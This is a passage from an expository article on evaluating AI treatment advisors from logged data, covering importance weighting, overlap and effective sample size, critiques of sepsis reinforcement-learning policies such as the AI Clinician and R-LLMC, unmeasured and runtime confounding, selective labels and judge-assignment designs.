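∇V ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ ∇log π(dᵢ|xᵢ)

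This estimate is also unbiased for a policy chosen in advance. But training repeats the step on the same records, so a group of patients who did unusually well by chance shifts the policy in the same direction each time.

In an extreme case, the record is detailed enough to identify each of the 1,000 patients, and the rule is "give every past survivor the treatment they got, and everyone who died the other one". All 745 survivors match the rule and none of the patients who died do, so plain weighting gives (475 + 450 + 300 + 250)/1000 = 1.475, a survival rate of 147.5%. Self-normalisation reduces this to exactly 100%, even though the rule contains nothing that would help a new patient.

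Ordinary training produces a milder version of this. Suppose there are 100 kinds of patient, with two equally good options for each kind, and the estimate for each option has an independent error with standard deviation 0.05. The errors largely cancel across the kinds for a fixed policy, leaving a standard error of 0.005. An advisor that picks the option with the higher estimate for each kind tends to choose options whose errors are favourable. Its estimated value will be too high by about 0.028 on average, and seeing more kinds of patient won't reduce this bias.

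Rarely tried options are the most dangerous, because their estimates vary most. If four severe patients received some treatment C and all lived, the direct method may predict certain survival, and the advisor will then recommend C to every severe patient. But even if C saves only half of such patients, all four will survive one time in 16. With a dozen treatments like this, each tried on four patients, there is a 54% chance that at least one will have no deaths.

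A separate set of patients, used only for the final evaluation, gives a fair estimate of the finished advisor's value but doesn't improve the advisor. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) measures success by the suboptimality gap, which is how much worse the learned policy performs than the best one available, and estimating a policy's value accurately doesn't reduce that gap.

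To reduce the gap, designers use pessimism, which means training the advisor on a cautious lower limit instead of the estimate. With four survivors out of four, the 95% lower limit for C is 0.47. For treatment A, with 240 survivors out of 400, it is 0.56, so the advisor recommends A. But an advisor trained this way stays close to what doctors already did, and it will pass over a rare treatment that really is better. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and advises against deploying a policy at all when the logged data cover its choices poorly.

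How much larger the safety margin must be depends on how many policies the training considers. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, prove an error bound for a direct estimate that holds for every policy on a finite list at once. For outcomes between 0 and 1, its sampling term is

√( 2 ln(2K/δ) / n )

where K is the number of policies and δ the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, this is 0.086 for a single policy and 0.187 for a million, so a large search is affordable. The bound has another term, however, for the outcome model's errors on patients unlike those who received the option. More searching won't enlarge it, but more patients with the same treatment habits may not reduce it either.

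### Advice written in free text

A language model gives its advice as text, and it almost never writes the same text twice. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) had a model write 20 exercise plans for each of several imaginary patients. The plans were similar in meaning, with average scores between 0.879 and 0.939 on a scale where identical texts score 1. But for the four patients whose highest scores were reported, no pair of plans scored above 0.988, so no two were identical.

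This eliminates overlap in practice. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that make it up. If a new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 10% higher than the old model did, the importance weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, and if each is 10% lower, the weight is less than a billionth.

When the text recommends one of a few treatments, the simplest solution is to have a program label each recommendation "A", "B" or "neither". The weights then use the probability of each label instead of the probability of the exact wording. This assumes that every text recommending A leads to the same result, which is reasonable if the doctor simply gives A, but less so if the wording also affects whether the patient finishes the course.

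The analyst must still know how often the old advisor would have recommended A to each patient. If the old advisor was a language model, the analyst can estimate this by running it again on the same record, provided the model version, prompt and randomness settings are the same as when the advice was given. The correct weight is 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives the recommendation the patient received. Dividing by the observed frequency gives weights that are too large on average, because 1/p rises steeply for small p. Athey and colleagues propose running the model until that recommendation has come up r times and using the number of runs divided by r as the weight, which averages exactly 1/p. If p is 0.2 and r is 5, this takes 25 runs on average, and 25/5 is the correct weight of 5.

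In other cases the text is itself the treatment, as with an exercise plan or a message to someone in distress, and no short list of options exists beforehand. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, group texts by closeness. Their system chooses a prompt, and a fixed language model turns the prompt into a sentence that a user sees. Ordinary weighting would compare the probabilities of the prompts. They compare how likely the new and old policies are to produce any sentence close in meaning to the one shown:

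w = π(sentences near s | x) / μ(sentences near s | x)

Overlap then requires only that the old system sometimes produced something similar. Widening the neighbourhood makes the weights less extreme but groups together more texts with different effects. The measure of closeness matters a lot, because two plans that differ only in a dose may score as almost identical on a general-purpose measure and have very different results.

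Kiyohara and colleagues tested this on film descriptions, with 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 logged interactions, and reported a fivefold average improvement in performance over other methods. A model trained on film ratings stood in for users and scored each description. Schweisthal and colleagues later found a much smaller advantage on the same benchmark, where their version of the method reached a value of 0.268, with a standard error of 0.046, against 0.227 for predicting rewards from prompts. Implementation details may explain part of the difference, but the fivefold figure shouldn't be taken as typical.

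Schweisthal and colleagues propose a method that learns the groups from data. A neural network assigns each logged text one of a few codes. It learns codes that predict the outcome and that each occur among all kinds of users. A second model learns which code works best for which users, considering only codes that the old system produced often enough for such users. To give advice, the program reruns the old system until it writes a text with the desired code.

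That last step prevents what they call the deployment gap. Suppose the code "encourage exercise" covers gentle plans that help 80% of patients and strenuous ones that help 30%, and the old system wrote nine gentle plans for every strenuous one. The logged value of the code is then 0.75. A new model told to encourage exercise might reverse the proportions, and its advice would help only 35% of patients. Drawing texts from the old system keeps the old mixture, so the estimated value still applies. However, the method can't learn to prefer gentle plans within the code. It also can't be used if doctors wrote the logged advice, because nobody can ask them for twenty more versions.

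On the film benchmark, the method raised the value from 0.103 to 0.236. On headlines, it improved on the old policy by 0.048, but randomly assigned codes improved on it by 0.040, and the difference is within the margin of error. All the rewards were synthetic or simulated, so neither set of experiments shows that the method would improve advice to real people.

Athey and colleagues ask a more limited question, whether some feature of the text, such as being concrete, improves the outcome. Their method requires the system to generate two texts for each user, show one at random and record both. The analyst keeps the pairs in which only one text is concrete, and compares users who saw the concrete text with users who saw the other. When both texts were equally likely to be shown, the effect is

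E[Y | shown concrete, other not] − E[Y | shown not, other concrete]

and otherwise each outcome gets a weight based on the recorded probabilities. Unrecorded facts about the user may influence which two texts the system writes, but they can't influence which one it shows. The comparison therefore remains valid even when ordinary weighting on the recorded facts would fail. Athey and colleagues demonstrate this in a linear model of letters that ask for loans. Concrete letters may also tell more stories or appeal more to guilt, and the estimate includes the effect of everything that comes along with concreteness in that system's writing. A different model might write concrete letters without the stories, and they might not work as well.

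## Why long courses of treatment leave little usable data

The estimators described so far assume one decision per patient. Many treatments involve a series of decisions, each of which depends on how the patient responded to the one before. In sepsis, for example, doctors adjust intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure) every few hours. Survival, the outcome that matters most, is known only at the end, so an analyst has to evaluate the advisor's choices over the whole course.

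Let x_t be the patient's record at step t and d_t the option taken then. The importance weight of a course of T decisions is the product of the weights of its steps:

W = [π(d₁|x₁) / μ(d₁|x₁)] × … × [π(d_T|x_T) / μ(d_T|x_T)]

The average of W times Y is still an unbiased estimate of the policy value if ignorability and overlap hold at every step, but multiplying across steps makes the weights very unequal.

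Suppose the advisor always recommends one particular option, and doctors chose that option two-thirds of the time. The weight of a step is then 1.5 if the doctor agreed and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is 2/3 × 1.5² = 1.5. If the steps are independent, the mean squares multiply too, and the effective sample size is roughly the number of patients divided by the result. For 500 patients and ten steps, that is

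500 / 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 8.7

Counting patients gives the same answer. Only (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, of the 500 patients received the recommended option at all ten steps, so each of those nine or so patients has to represent 58. After 13 steps, two or three remain. To keep half of the 500 through ten steps, the doctors would have to agree with the advisor 93% of the time at each step, and an advisor that close to current practice has little room to improve on it.

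Less data is lost when results arrive during treatment. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) contrasts sepsis with diabetes, where a reward can be assigned to every blood-sugar reading. Evaluating a reward at the third step requires only the weights for the first three steps, so patients whose treatment later differed from the AI's recommendations still provide usable data. When survival is the only reward, the whole course of treatment has to match those recommendations.

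### Working backwards from the outcome

Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying weights by extending the direct method to many steps. Q(x, d) stands for the average final outcome of patients with record x who get option d now and follow the target policy from then on. At the last decision, this is simply the average of Y. At any earlier one,

Q(x_t, d_t) = E[ Σ_d π(d|X_{t+1}) Q(X_{t+1}, d) | x_t, d_t ]

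The analyst first fits a model that predicts survival from the last record and the last treatment. The analyst then moves one step earlier and fits again, replacing the outcome with the first model's prediction for the next record, averaged over the options that the target policy would choose there. The analyst repeats this for each earlier step until reaching the first decision.

The method can evaluate a course that no patient ever received. Suppose half the patients in a record got A on the first day and B on the second, and the other half got B and then A. Every weight for the policy "A on both days" is zero. But 60% of the patients who started on A had improved by the second day. Among those who got A on the second day, 90% of the improved patients survived and 50% of the others. Fitted Q evaluation joins the two pieces:

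0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

This assumes that an improved patient responds to A the same way whichever drug caused the improvement. If a second dose of A is toxic, the figure of 0.74 is too high. Adding the first day's treatment to the record would remove this assumption, but no patient in the data received A twice, so the model would have to extrapolate.

Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Almost none had gone without it, so the learning algorithm had to extrapolate the results of minimal treatment, with almost no data to show that they would be worse.

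The doubly robust estimator also extends to many steps by adding a weighted correction at each one. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that it still depends on the effective sample size, because its corrections use the multiplied weights.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known sepsis advisor of this kind is the AI Clinician. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented it in *Nature Medicine* in 2018 and said it had learned optimal treatment strategies. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor every four hours, with 90-day survival as the reward. On average, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. Its estimated value, calculated by self-normalised weighting of old records, was higher than the doctors'.

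Earlier that year, Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team, had examined a policy with a very similar design. They used the records of 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and repeatedly set aside a fifth of them for testing. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had received what the policy recommended at every step. Those 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a short course of treatment has fewer chances to differ from the policy. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients at every step.

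The policy of never giving either treatment scored highest on one weighted estimator. Only patients whom doctors had left untreated could count towards that score, and they were less ill to begin with. A purely model-based estimate for the learned policy had much less variance but was too optimistic. It was about 70, when a score of 50 would already mean that nobody died during stays of average length. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies chose the same treatment as the original policy only 26% of the time.

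In 2019 Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician, reporting among other things that a policy of giving no drugs usually outscored the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that weighting evaluates such a policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias would have led the AI Clinician to recommend no drugs either, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a fair answer to the charge that the system had learned to withhold treatment, but it doesn't establish that enough patients had received the treatment it recommended for the score to be reliable.

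Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, but this measures overlap at a single step. Even if doctors had agreed with the AI Clinician half the time, only about one 13-step course in 8,200 would match its recommendations at every step. Komorowski and colleagues also simulated 2.5 million courses under the doctors' policy, and the predicted mortality was 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. This close fit does not test the model's predictions for other treatment. They described the work as a proof of concept and said that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

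*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reported that a successor, AI Clinician II, outscored both the doctors and the original on several estimators. The paper capped the weight of each course at ten billion, which is high enough for one patient to outweigh all the others combined. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) rejected off-policy evaluation on the grounds that a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients would score well, because doctors almost never did so and the deaths of treated patients would get almost no weight.

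More data does not solve the problem when the policies differ enough. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a paper on drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, evaluated one policy on 44,894 patients and obtained an effective sample size of 93.6. That is 0.21% of the patients, below the recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

One proposed remedy is to ask people to estimate the results of the options not taken. In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 simulated patients per dataset, *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) obtained an effective sample size of 994 in the ideal case where these annotations were the true values. Real annotators would give opinions, and their errors would carry into the estimate. In *ClinSDT*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead evaluate policies using a learned model of patients'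 responses. Their reward is the change in a severity score rather than survival, and the evaluations depend on the model's accuracy for treatments that doctors didn't give.

### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) studied a simpler decision. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add a second one, vasopressin, but disagree about when. The researchers used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a program to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They tested the resulting rule on 628 more patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others.

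In the other hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37.

A rule for when to start a drug is easier to evaluate than one that sets a new dose every few hours, because in most hours the doctor does not start the drug and the rule does not recommend starting it. Even so, few patients started vasopressin at the recommended time. The rule recommended it for 8,884 patients. Of these, 2,362 received it, 338 of them in the recommended hour, which is at most 4% of the 8,884.

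With self-normalised weighting, the rule's estimated score was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 patients from the original hospitals alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129. The main article gives no effective sample size, so a reader can't tell how many patients the overall result depends on. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *ABC'S of AI* that the scoring deducted 20 points for a death and added one for a reduction in norepinephrine. Because the small rewards can recur every hour, they can add up to more than the penalty for death, so the points don't measure lives saved.

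A separate analysis found that the odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule, but comparisons of this kind can mislead. Gottesman and colleagues had plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose their sepsis policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, but this was weak evidence for the policy because a random policy and a policy of no treatment produced similar curves. The curves were similar because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

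Kalimouttou and colleagues took more care, adjusting for recorded severity hour by hour. They also tested three simple rules for starting vasopressin, and none showed the same benefit. Murray and colleagues object that these rules started the drug too late to be realistic alternatives. The association with survival also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. In earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, so a reduction as large as the study's would be surprising.

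Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule to treat patients. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that could settle much of the question. The trial assigns whole hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

### A language model proposes, a critic selects

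*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* returns to the harder problem of repeated doses with a system called R-LLMC. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to predict which of 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses doctors would choose next. The program restricts the model to valid dose codes, so it can calculate the exact probability of each combination. This avoids the loss of overlap that comes with free text.

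A separate critic, a set of small numerical networks, was trained on recorded survival to estimate how well each combination is likely to turn out. Every four hours, the program draws eight proposals from the language model. It discards those for which the critic's two estimates differ widely, unless that would leave none, and recommends the remaining proposal with the highest estimated value. A language model writes an explanation only after the choice is made, so the explanation can't affect it.

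The probability that R-LLMC recommends combination d has an exact formula:

π(d|x) = F(d)⁸ − F⁻(d)⁸

Here F(d) is the total probability of the proposals that rank no higher than d, and F⁻(d) is the total for those that rank below it. If the model proposes the top-ranked combination 10% of the time, the program recommends it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the model proposes the bottom-ranked combination equally often, the program recommends it with probability 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. So selection can move the advice far from the doctors' habits even though the program recommends only combinations the model would propose.

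The researchers tested the system on 4,787 decisions from 500 patients excluded from training. Survival counts as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for longer stays, so every true policy value lies between −1 and +1.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate | Effective sample size | Weights clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors (estimated) | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47% |
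| Network in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 | 18% |
| Network that imitates doctors | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.46 | 0.2% |
| Random choice | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 | 0.8% |

The doubly robust estimate of R-LLMC's gain over the doctors is 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Each patient who survives instead of dying adds about 2 to the total, so this gain would mean roughly 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where 15 per 100 died. Fitted Q evaluation estimates a gain of 0.118, or about six fewer deaths per 100. But its estimate for the doctors is 0.100 lower than the doubly robust one, a difference almost as large as the 0.118 gain.

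An effective sample of 1.9 means a handful of people supply nearly all the evidence from complete courses. One patient has two-thirds of the final weight. More patients contribute to the corrections for early decisions, where fewer weights have been multiplied together. The interval still looks narrow because the researchers computed it by bootstrapping, or recalculating the estimate on random redraws of the same 500 patients. If the few heavily weighted patients all survived, no redraw can contain a heavily weighted patient who died. The researchers also kept the prediction models fixed throughout, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about them.

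The clipped weights show how often R-LLMC's advice differed from what the doctors did. The researchers clipped the weight of each step to between 1/20 and 20. If the model of the doctors' behaviour is accurate, weights average 1 over the doctors' choices, so no more than one in 20 can exceed 20. Nearly all of the 47% that were clipped must then have been below 1/20, which means that in over 40% of decisions the doctor chose something R-LLMC would hardly ever recommend.

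The random policy is a useful check because nobody would expect it to be good. Its doubly robust estimate of −1.498 is worse than if every patient had died, while its fitted Q estimate of +0.395 would mean that about 70% survived. A doubly robust estimate can fall outside the possible range because each step adds a weighted correction, and here one patient accounts for 99% of the final weight. The researchers regard agreement between the two methods as more informative than either result alone, and both favour R-LLMC over the doctors. However, both methods use the same fitted predictions, so an error there can bias both estimates in the same direction.

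### Why imitation doesn't help

Surprisingly, even a network trained to imitate doctors has an effective sample of only 2.46. The weights compare its estimate of the doctors' behaviour with the estimate from the network that supplies μ. Both networks learned from the same decisions, but they had different random starting points, and the researchers sharpened the imitator's probabilities so that it favoured likely choices more strongly.

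Even small differences between the imitator and μ are enough to leave little usable data. Suppose the imitator gives the doctor's choice twice the probability that μ does in a third of decisions, and half the probability in the rest. The weights are then 2 and 1/2, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 4/3 + 1/6 = 1.5, as in the opening example. Ten steps therefore leave the equivalent of about nine patients out of 500, and longer stays leave fewer. No single weight is near the cap of 20, which is why only 0.2% of the imitator's weights needed clipping.

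The resulting estimate of −0.481 would mean that about three-quarters of patients die under a policy that copies doctors, only 15% of whose patients died. The doctors' effective sample size of 500 is not reassuring either, because it comes from dividing μ by itself and would be 500 even if μ described their behaviour badly.

The researchers claim that the gain in estimated value came from selection by the critic, not from the language model. When they replaced the language model with a small numerical network and kept the selection step, the doubly robust estimate was practically the same, at 0.880. They don't claim that the records adequately cover what R-LLMC recommends or that its advice would reduce mortality, and they say it would need testing on new patients before any clinical use.

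They also tried the system on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, where it chose only the level of vasopressor. This time they blended each policy with the local doctors' estimated behaviour until the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the number of patients used for the check. The gain over the doctors fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The setting also differed in other ways, but blending alone tends to shrink any gain because it pulls the advice towards current practice.

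## When decisions were made for reasons not on record

When a doctor sees that a patient looks ill, chooses the treatment accordingly and writes nothing down, an unrecorded fact U influences both the treatment and the outcome, so ignorability fails. An analyst can tell from a small effective sample size that few old cases match the new advice, but has no comparable sign of this problem.

In the hospital example, suppose the doctors could see whether a case was mild or severe but never recorded it. The data would then show only that 335 of 500 patients survived on A and 410 of 500 survived on B. The outcome model and the treatment probabilities must now both leave out severity. As before when both left it out, all three estimators give 0.67 for A, and they all give 0.82 for B. The true values are 0.775 for A and 0.70 for B.

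Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, derive a formula for this kind of error. For option d and patients with record x, it is

Σ_u m(x, u, d) × [ P(u | x, d) − P(u | x) ]

where m(x, u, d) is the average outcome under d of patients with record x and unrecorded fact u. Severe cases make up 80% of the patients on A but 50% of all patients, so the error for A is

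0.60 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.95 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.105

and the same calculation for B gives +0.12. The error disappears if U has no influence on the choice of treatment, or none on survival.

The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula, so more data only makes the wrong answer more precise. The 95% interval for A runs from 0.63 to 0.71 with 1,000 patients and from 0.666 to 0.674 with 100,000, still well below 0.775. The usual safeguards don't help either. The effective sample size for "A for everyone" rises from 320 to 500 when severity is missing from the records, because the weights become equal. A pessimistic advisor would compare the lower limits, 0.63 for A and 0.79 for B, and recommend B.

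The same two lines of data could have come from a hospital that chose treatments by tossing a coin, where B really is better by 15 percentage points. No analysis of these records can distinguish the two hospitals, so any correction needs further data or assumptions.

### Training on the patients who survived

A simple way to train on outcomes is to keep only the successful cases and fine-tune the advisor to imitate the decisions in them. Of the 745 survivors, 410 had received B. An advisor that began by recommending each treatment half the time will therefore end up recommending B, the worse treatment, 55% of the time. By Bayes' rule, selecting survivors multiplies the odds of B by the ratio of the recorded survival rates:

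P(B | survived) / P(A | survived) = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.82 / 0.67) = 1.22

Suppose the engineers repeat the procedure, each time reweighting the records to match the advisor's current recommendations before selecting the survivors. The odds of the advisor recommending B grow by the same factor in every round, and after ten rounds it recommends B 88% of the time. If they continue until it always recommends B, 75 more patients in every 1,000 will die than if it always recommended A.

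If the doctors had recorded severity, the same training would have moved the advisor slightly in the right direction, raising its probability of recommending A from 20% to 21% for mild patients and from 80% to 83% for severe ones.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) warn in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* that when records omit clinical context, a learned policy may copy doctors who withdrew treatment from patients they had moved to comfort care.

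### Facts on record that the advisor can't use

Sometimes the old data do contain every fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but the advisor won't have all of them when it gives advice. Coston and colleagues call this runtime confounding. Their main example is a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The staff hear the allegations, but the agency's software can't process speech during the call. Law or ethics may also rule out some inputs, such as race, and an organisation may leave others out to keep the model simple enough to explain.

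Let V be the facts the advisor will have, and Z the recorded facts it won't. Engineers often delete Z from the training data so that the advisor trains only on what it will have in use. This makes Z an unmeasured confounder, and in the hospital example the estimates go back to 0.67 and 0.82. Having the advisor guess Z from V doesn't help, because the guess contains no information beyond V.

The remedy is to use Z in training and then average it out. The analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome of each option from V and Z, then averages the predictions for each option over all patients with the same V, whichever option they received. In the hospital example, this gives the correct values for A and B. The advisor now recommends A, even though its inputs don't include how ill the patient is.

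Coston and colleagues tested this on over 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They predicted whether a family would be offered services if staff investigated the report, with race and the allegations as Z. The mean squared error was 0.290 when they discarded Z, 0.249 with the two-step method and 0.248 with a doubly robust version. These figures assume that race and the allegations were the only confounders missing from V, so they don't capture error from anything else that influenced the staff. But in simulations with random forests, a flexible kind of prediction model, discarding Z worked best when confounding was weak, because the extra estimation step added more error than the bias did.

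The clinic that uses an advisor may also differ from the hospital that supplied the data. Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, extend the approach to this case and to prediction intervals. They assume that patients with the same V would do equally well in both places. If 70% of the clinic's patients were severe instead of 50%, and V didn't reflect this, their survival rate on A would be 0.705 and the estimate of 0.775 would be too high.

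For a series of decisions, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, correct the importance weight at each step:

π(d | v) / μ(d | v, z)

The advisor's probability can depend only on V, but the doctors' probability must still account for Z. In simulated data with 8,000 courses of five decisions, the corrected method stayed close to an advisor with access to Z. A method that discarded Z learned worse policies as confounding grew, and its 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

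Correcting the bias doesn't give the advisor the missing information. Kim and colleagues also used a simulator of Alzheimer's disease and withheld six facts from the advisor, including the disease subtype. The correction made little difference to the value of the learned policy. Showing the advisor the subtype raised that value by 6.05 points on the simulator's scale, while each of the other five facts added almost nothing. The researchers' procedure for choosing which fact to collect picked the subtype in only 59% of runs, even when collection was free, and usually picked nothing in the rest.

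### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

A court must release a defendant before trial to find out whether they would commit a crime or miss a hearing. Likewise, a lender must make a loan to find out whether the applicant will repay it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

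Which outcome is observed can depend on more than the official's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that after a judge sets bail, the defendant still has to find the money, so detention depends partly on wealth. Loan applicants can turn down the terms they are offered, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that they probably do so for private reasons. U can therefore include things that the judge or lender never knew.

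*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that the data give a single answer if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same record, those released and those detained would have behaved alike on average. This is ignorability again, applied only to the outcome of interest. Without this assumption, the data generally give only a range. Scoring an algorithm on released defendants alone can also overstate its accuracy, because the score leaves out its mistakes about detained people who would have stayed out of trouble.

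*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* gives an example in which missing outcomes make the riskier group look safer. The record contains only age, but judges also see gender. They demand bail from young men, who would miss court 20% of the time, and release everyone else. Young women miss court 5% of the time and older defendants 10%, so among those released, the young look safer than the old. But four in five young defendants are men, so the true rate for the young is 17%. An algorithm trained on released defendants would wrongly choose to release the young rather than the old.

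The same paper argues that such reversals are rare in practice, because they require risk to vary much more within one group than within another. To test this, the researchers generated artificial outcomes from 165,055 real cases and hid most of the recorded facts from the algorithm. Rules learned from released defendants were almost identical to the best rules possible with the remaining facts. This is encouraging for an advisor that only ranks people by a single risk. However, the hidden facts all came from the court's records, so the test doesn't cover anything judges noticed but nobody wrote down. An advisor choosing between A and B also has to compare two estimates, and in the hospital example one is too high and the other too low.

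De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when everything relevant is on record. For example, if judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes to reweight. The paper proposes filling the gap with the experts' judgement, by assuming that the outcome would have been bad in cases that experts consistently turn down. If the experts share a prejudice, the algorithm will learn it as if it were fact.

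### Recovering severity from clinical notes

The most direct remedy for an unrecorded fact is to look for it elsewhere in the records. A doctor who left the severity field blank may still have written "looks very unwell" in the notes, and a language model can turn such remarks into structured data. The estimates are correct if the notes contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and if the model reads them correctly.

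Reading them fairly well isn't enough. Suppose a model labels each patient mild or severe, with errors that depend on neither the treatment nor the outcome. Adjusting for its labels gives these estimates:

| Labels correct | Survival on A | Survival on B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.670 | 0.820 |
| 80% | 0.698 | 0.788 |
| 90% | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| 95% | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| 100% | 0.775 | 0.700 |

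Even with 90% of the labels correct, the worse treatment looks better. The timing of notes also matters, because notes written after treatment began may describe its effects, and adjusting for them would remove part of the benefit the analyst wants to measure.

### Lenient and strict deciders

An instrument is something that changes which option people get but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes. Courts often assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Comparing the defendants of strict and lenient judges can therefore reveal the effect of detention, even though each judge acts on unrecorded facts.

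Suppose the hospital assigns patients at random to two doctors. The first gives A to 30% of mild patients and 90% of severe ones, or 60% overall. The second gives it to 10% and 70%, or 40% overall. Survival is 75.25% with the first doctor and 73.75% with the second. Since their patients are alike, the analyst can attribute the difference to the extra use of A:

(0.7525 − 0.7375) / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.075

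This is the true average effect, and the analyst found it without knowing any patient's severity. But the estimate is imprecise because it divides a small difference by 0.2. Detecting a gap of 1.5 percentage points takes about 13,200 patients per doctor, using the earlier power calculation. Dividing by 0.2 also magnifies bias. If the first doctor visits patients more often and this saves one more patient in 100, the estimate rises to 0.125.

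*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (Mungan, 2026) lists four conditions for this method. Assignment to deciders must be random, the deciders must differ in how often they choose the option, and they must affect outcomes only through that choice. The fourth condition, monotonicity, is that anyone who gets the option from one decider would also get it from any decider who chooses it more often.

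Even when all four hold, the result covers only people whose treatment depends on who decides. Here it equals the population average because the two doctors differ equally over mild and severe patients. If they differed only over severe patients, the result would be 0.10. "A for everyone" would also change the treatment of many patients whom both doctors would treat the same way, and the result gives no information about them.

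Monotonicity is hard to check because nobody sees how a second judge would have decided the same case. When it fails, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Suppose A helps both mild and severe patients, and that, per 100 patients, the first doctor gives A to 30 more mild patients than the second does, and to 20 fewer severe ones. This saves 1.5 more lives among the mild patients and 2 fewer among the severe ones. The calculation divides the net loss of 0.5 lives by the ten extra patients given A, which yields −0.05, as if A were harmful.

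Mungan proves that such failures should be expected when deciders differ in skill and start without a strong leaning either way. If most defendants are dangerous, the more accurate judges will detain more people overall but fewer of the harmless ones, so judges with higher detention rates will be less likely to detain a harmless defendant. Even a weaker form of monotonicity fails in this case, one that requires only that each person's chance of detention be positively correlated with judges' detention rates. Mungan cites a study of radiologists in which those who wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. Monotonicity may be more likely to hold in criminal courts because the presumption of innocence gives judges a strong leaning.

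Differences between deciders help in another way when labels are selective. A lenient judge releases people whom a strict one would have detained, so their outcomes are observed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the decider as an instrumental variable to train a classifier on such data.

### Two imperfect signs of severity

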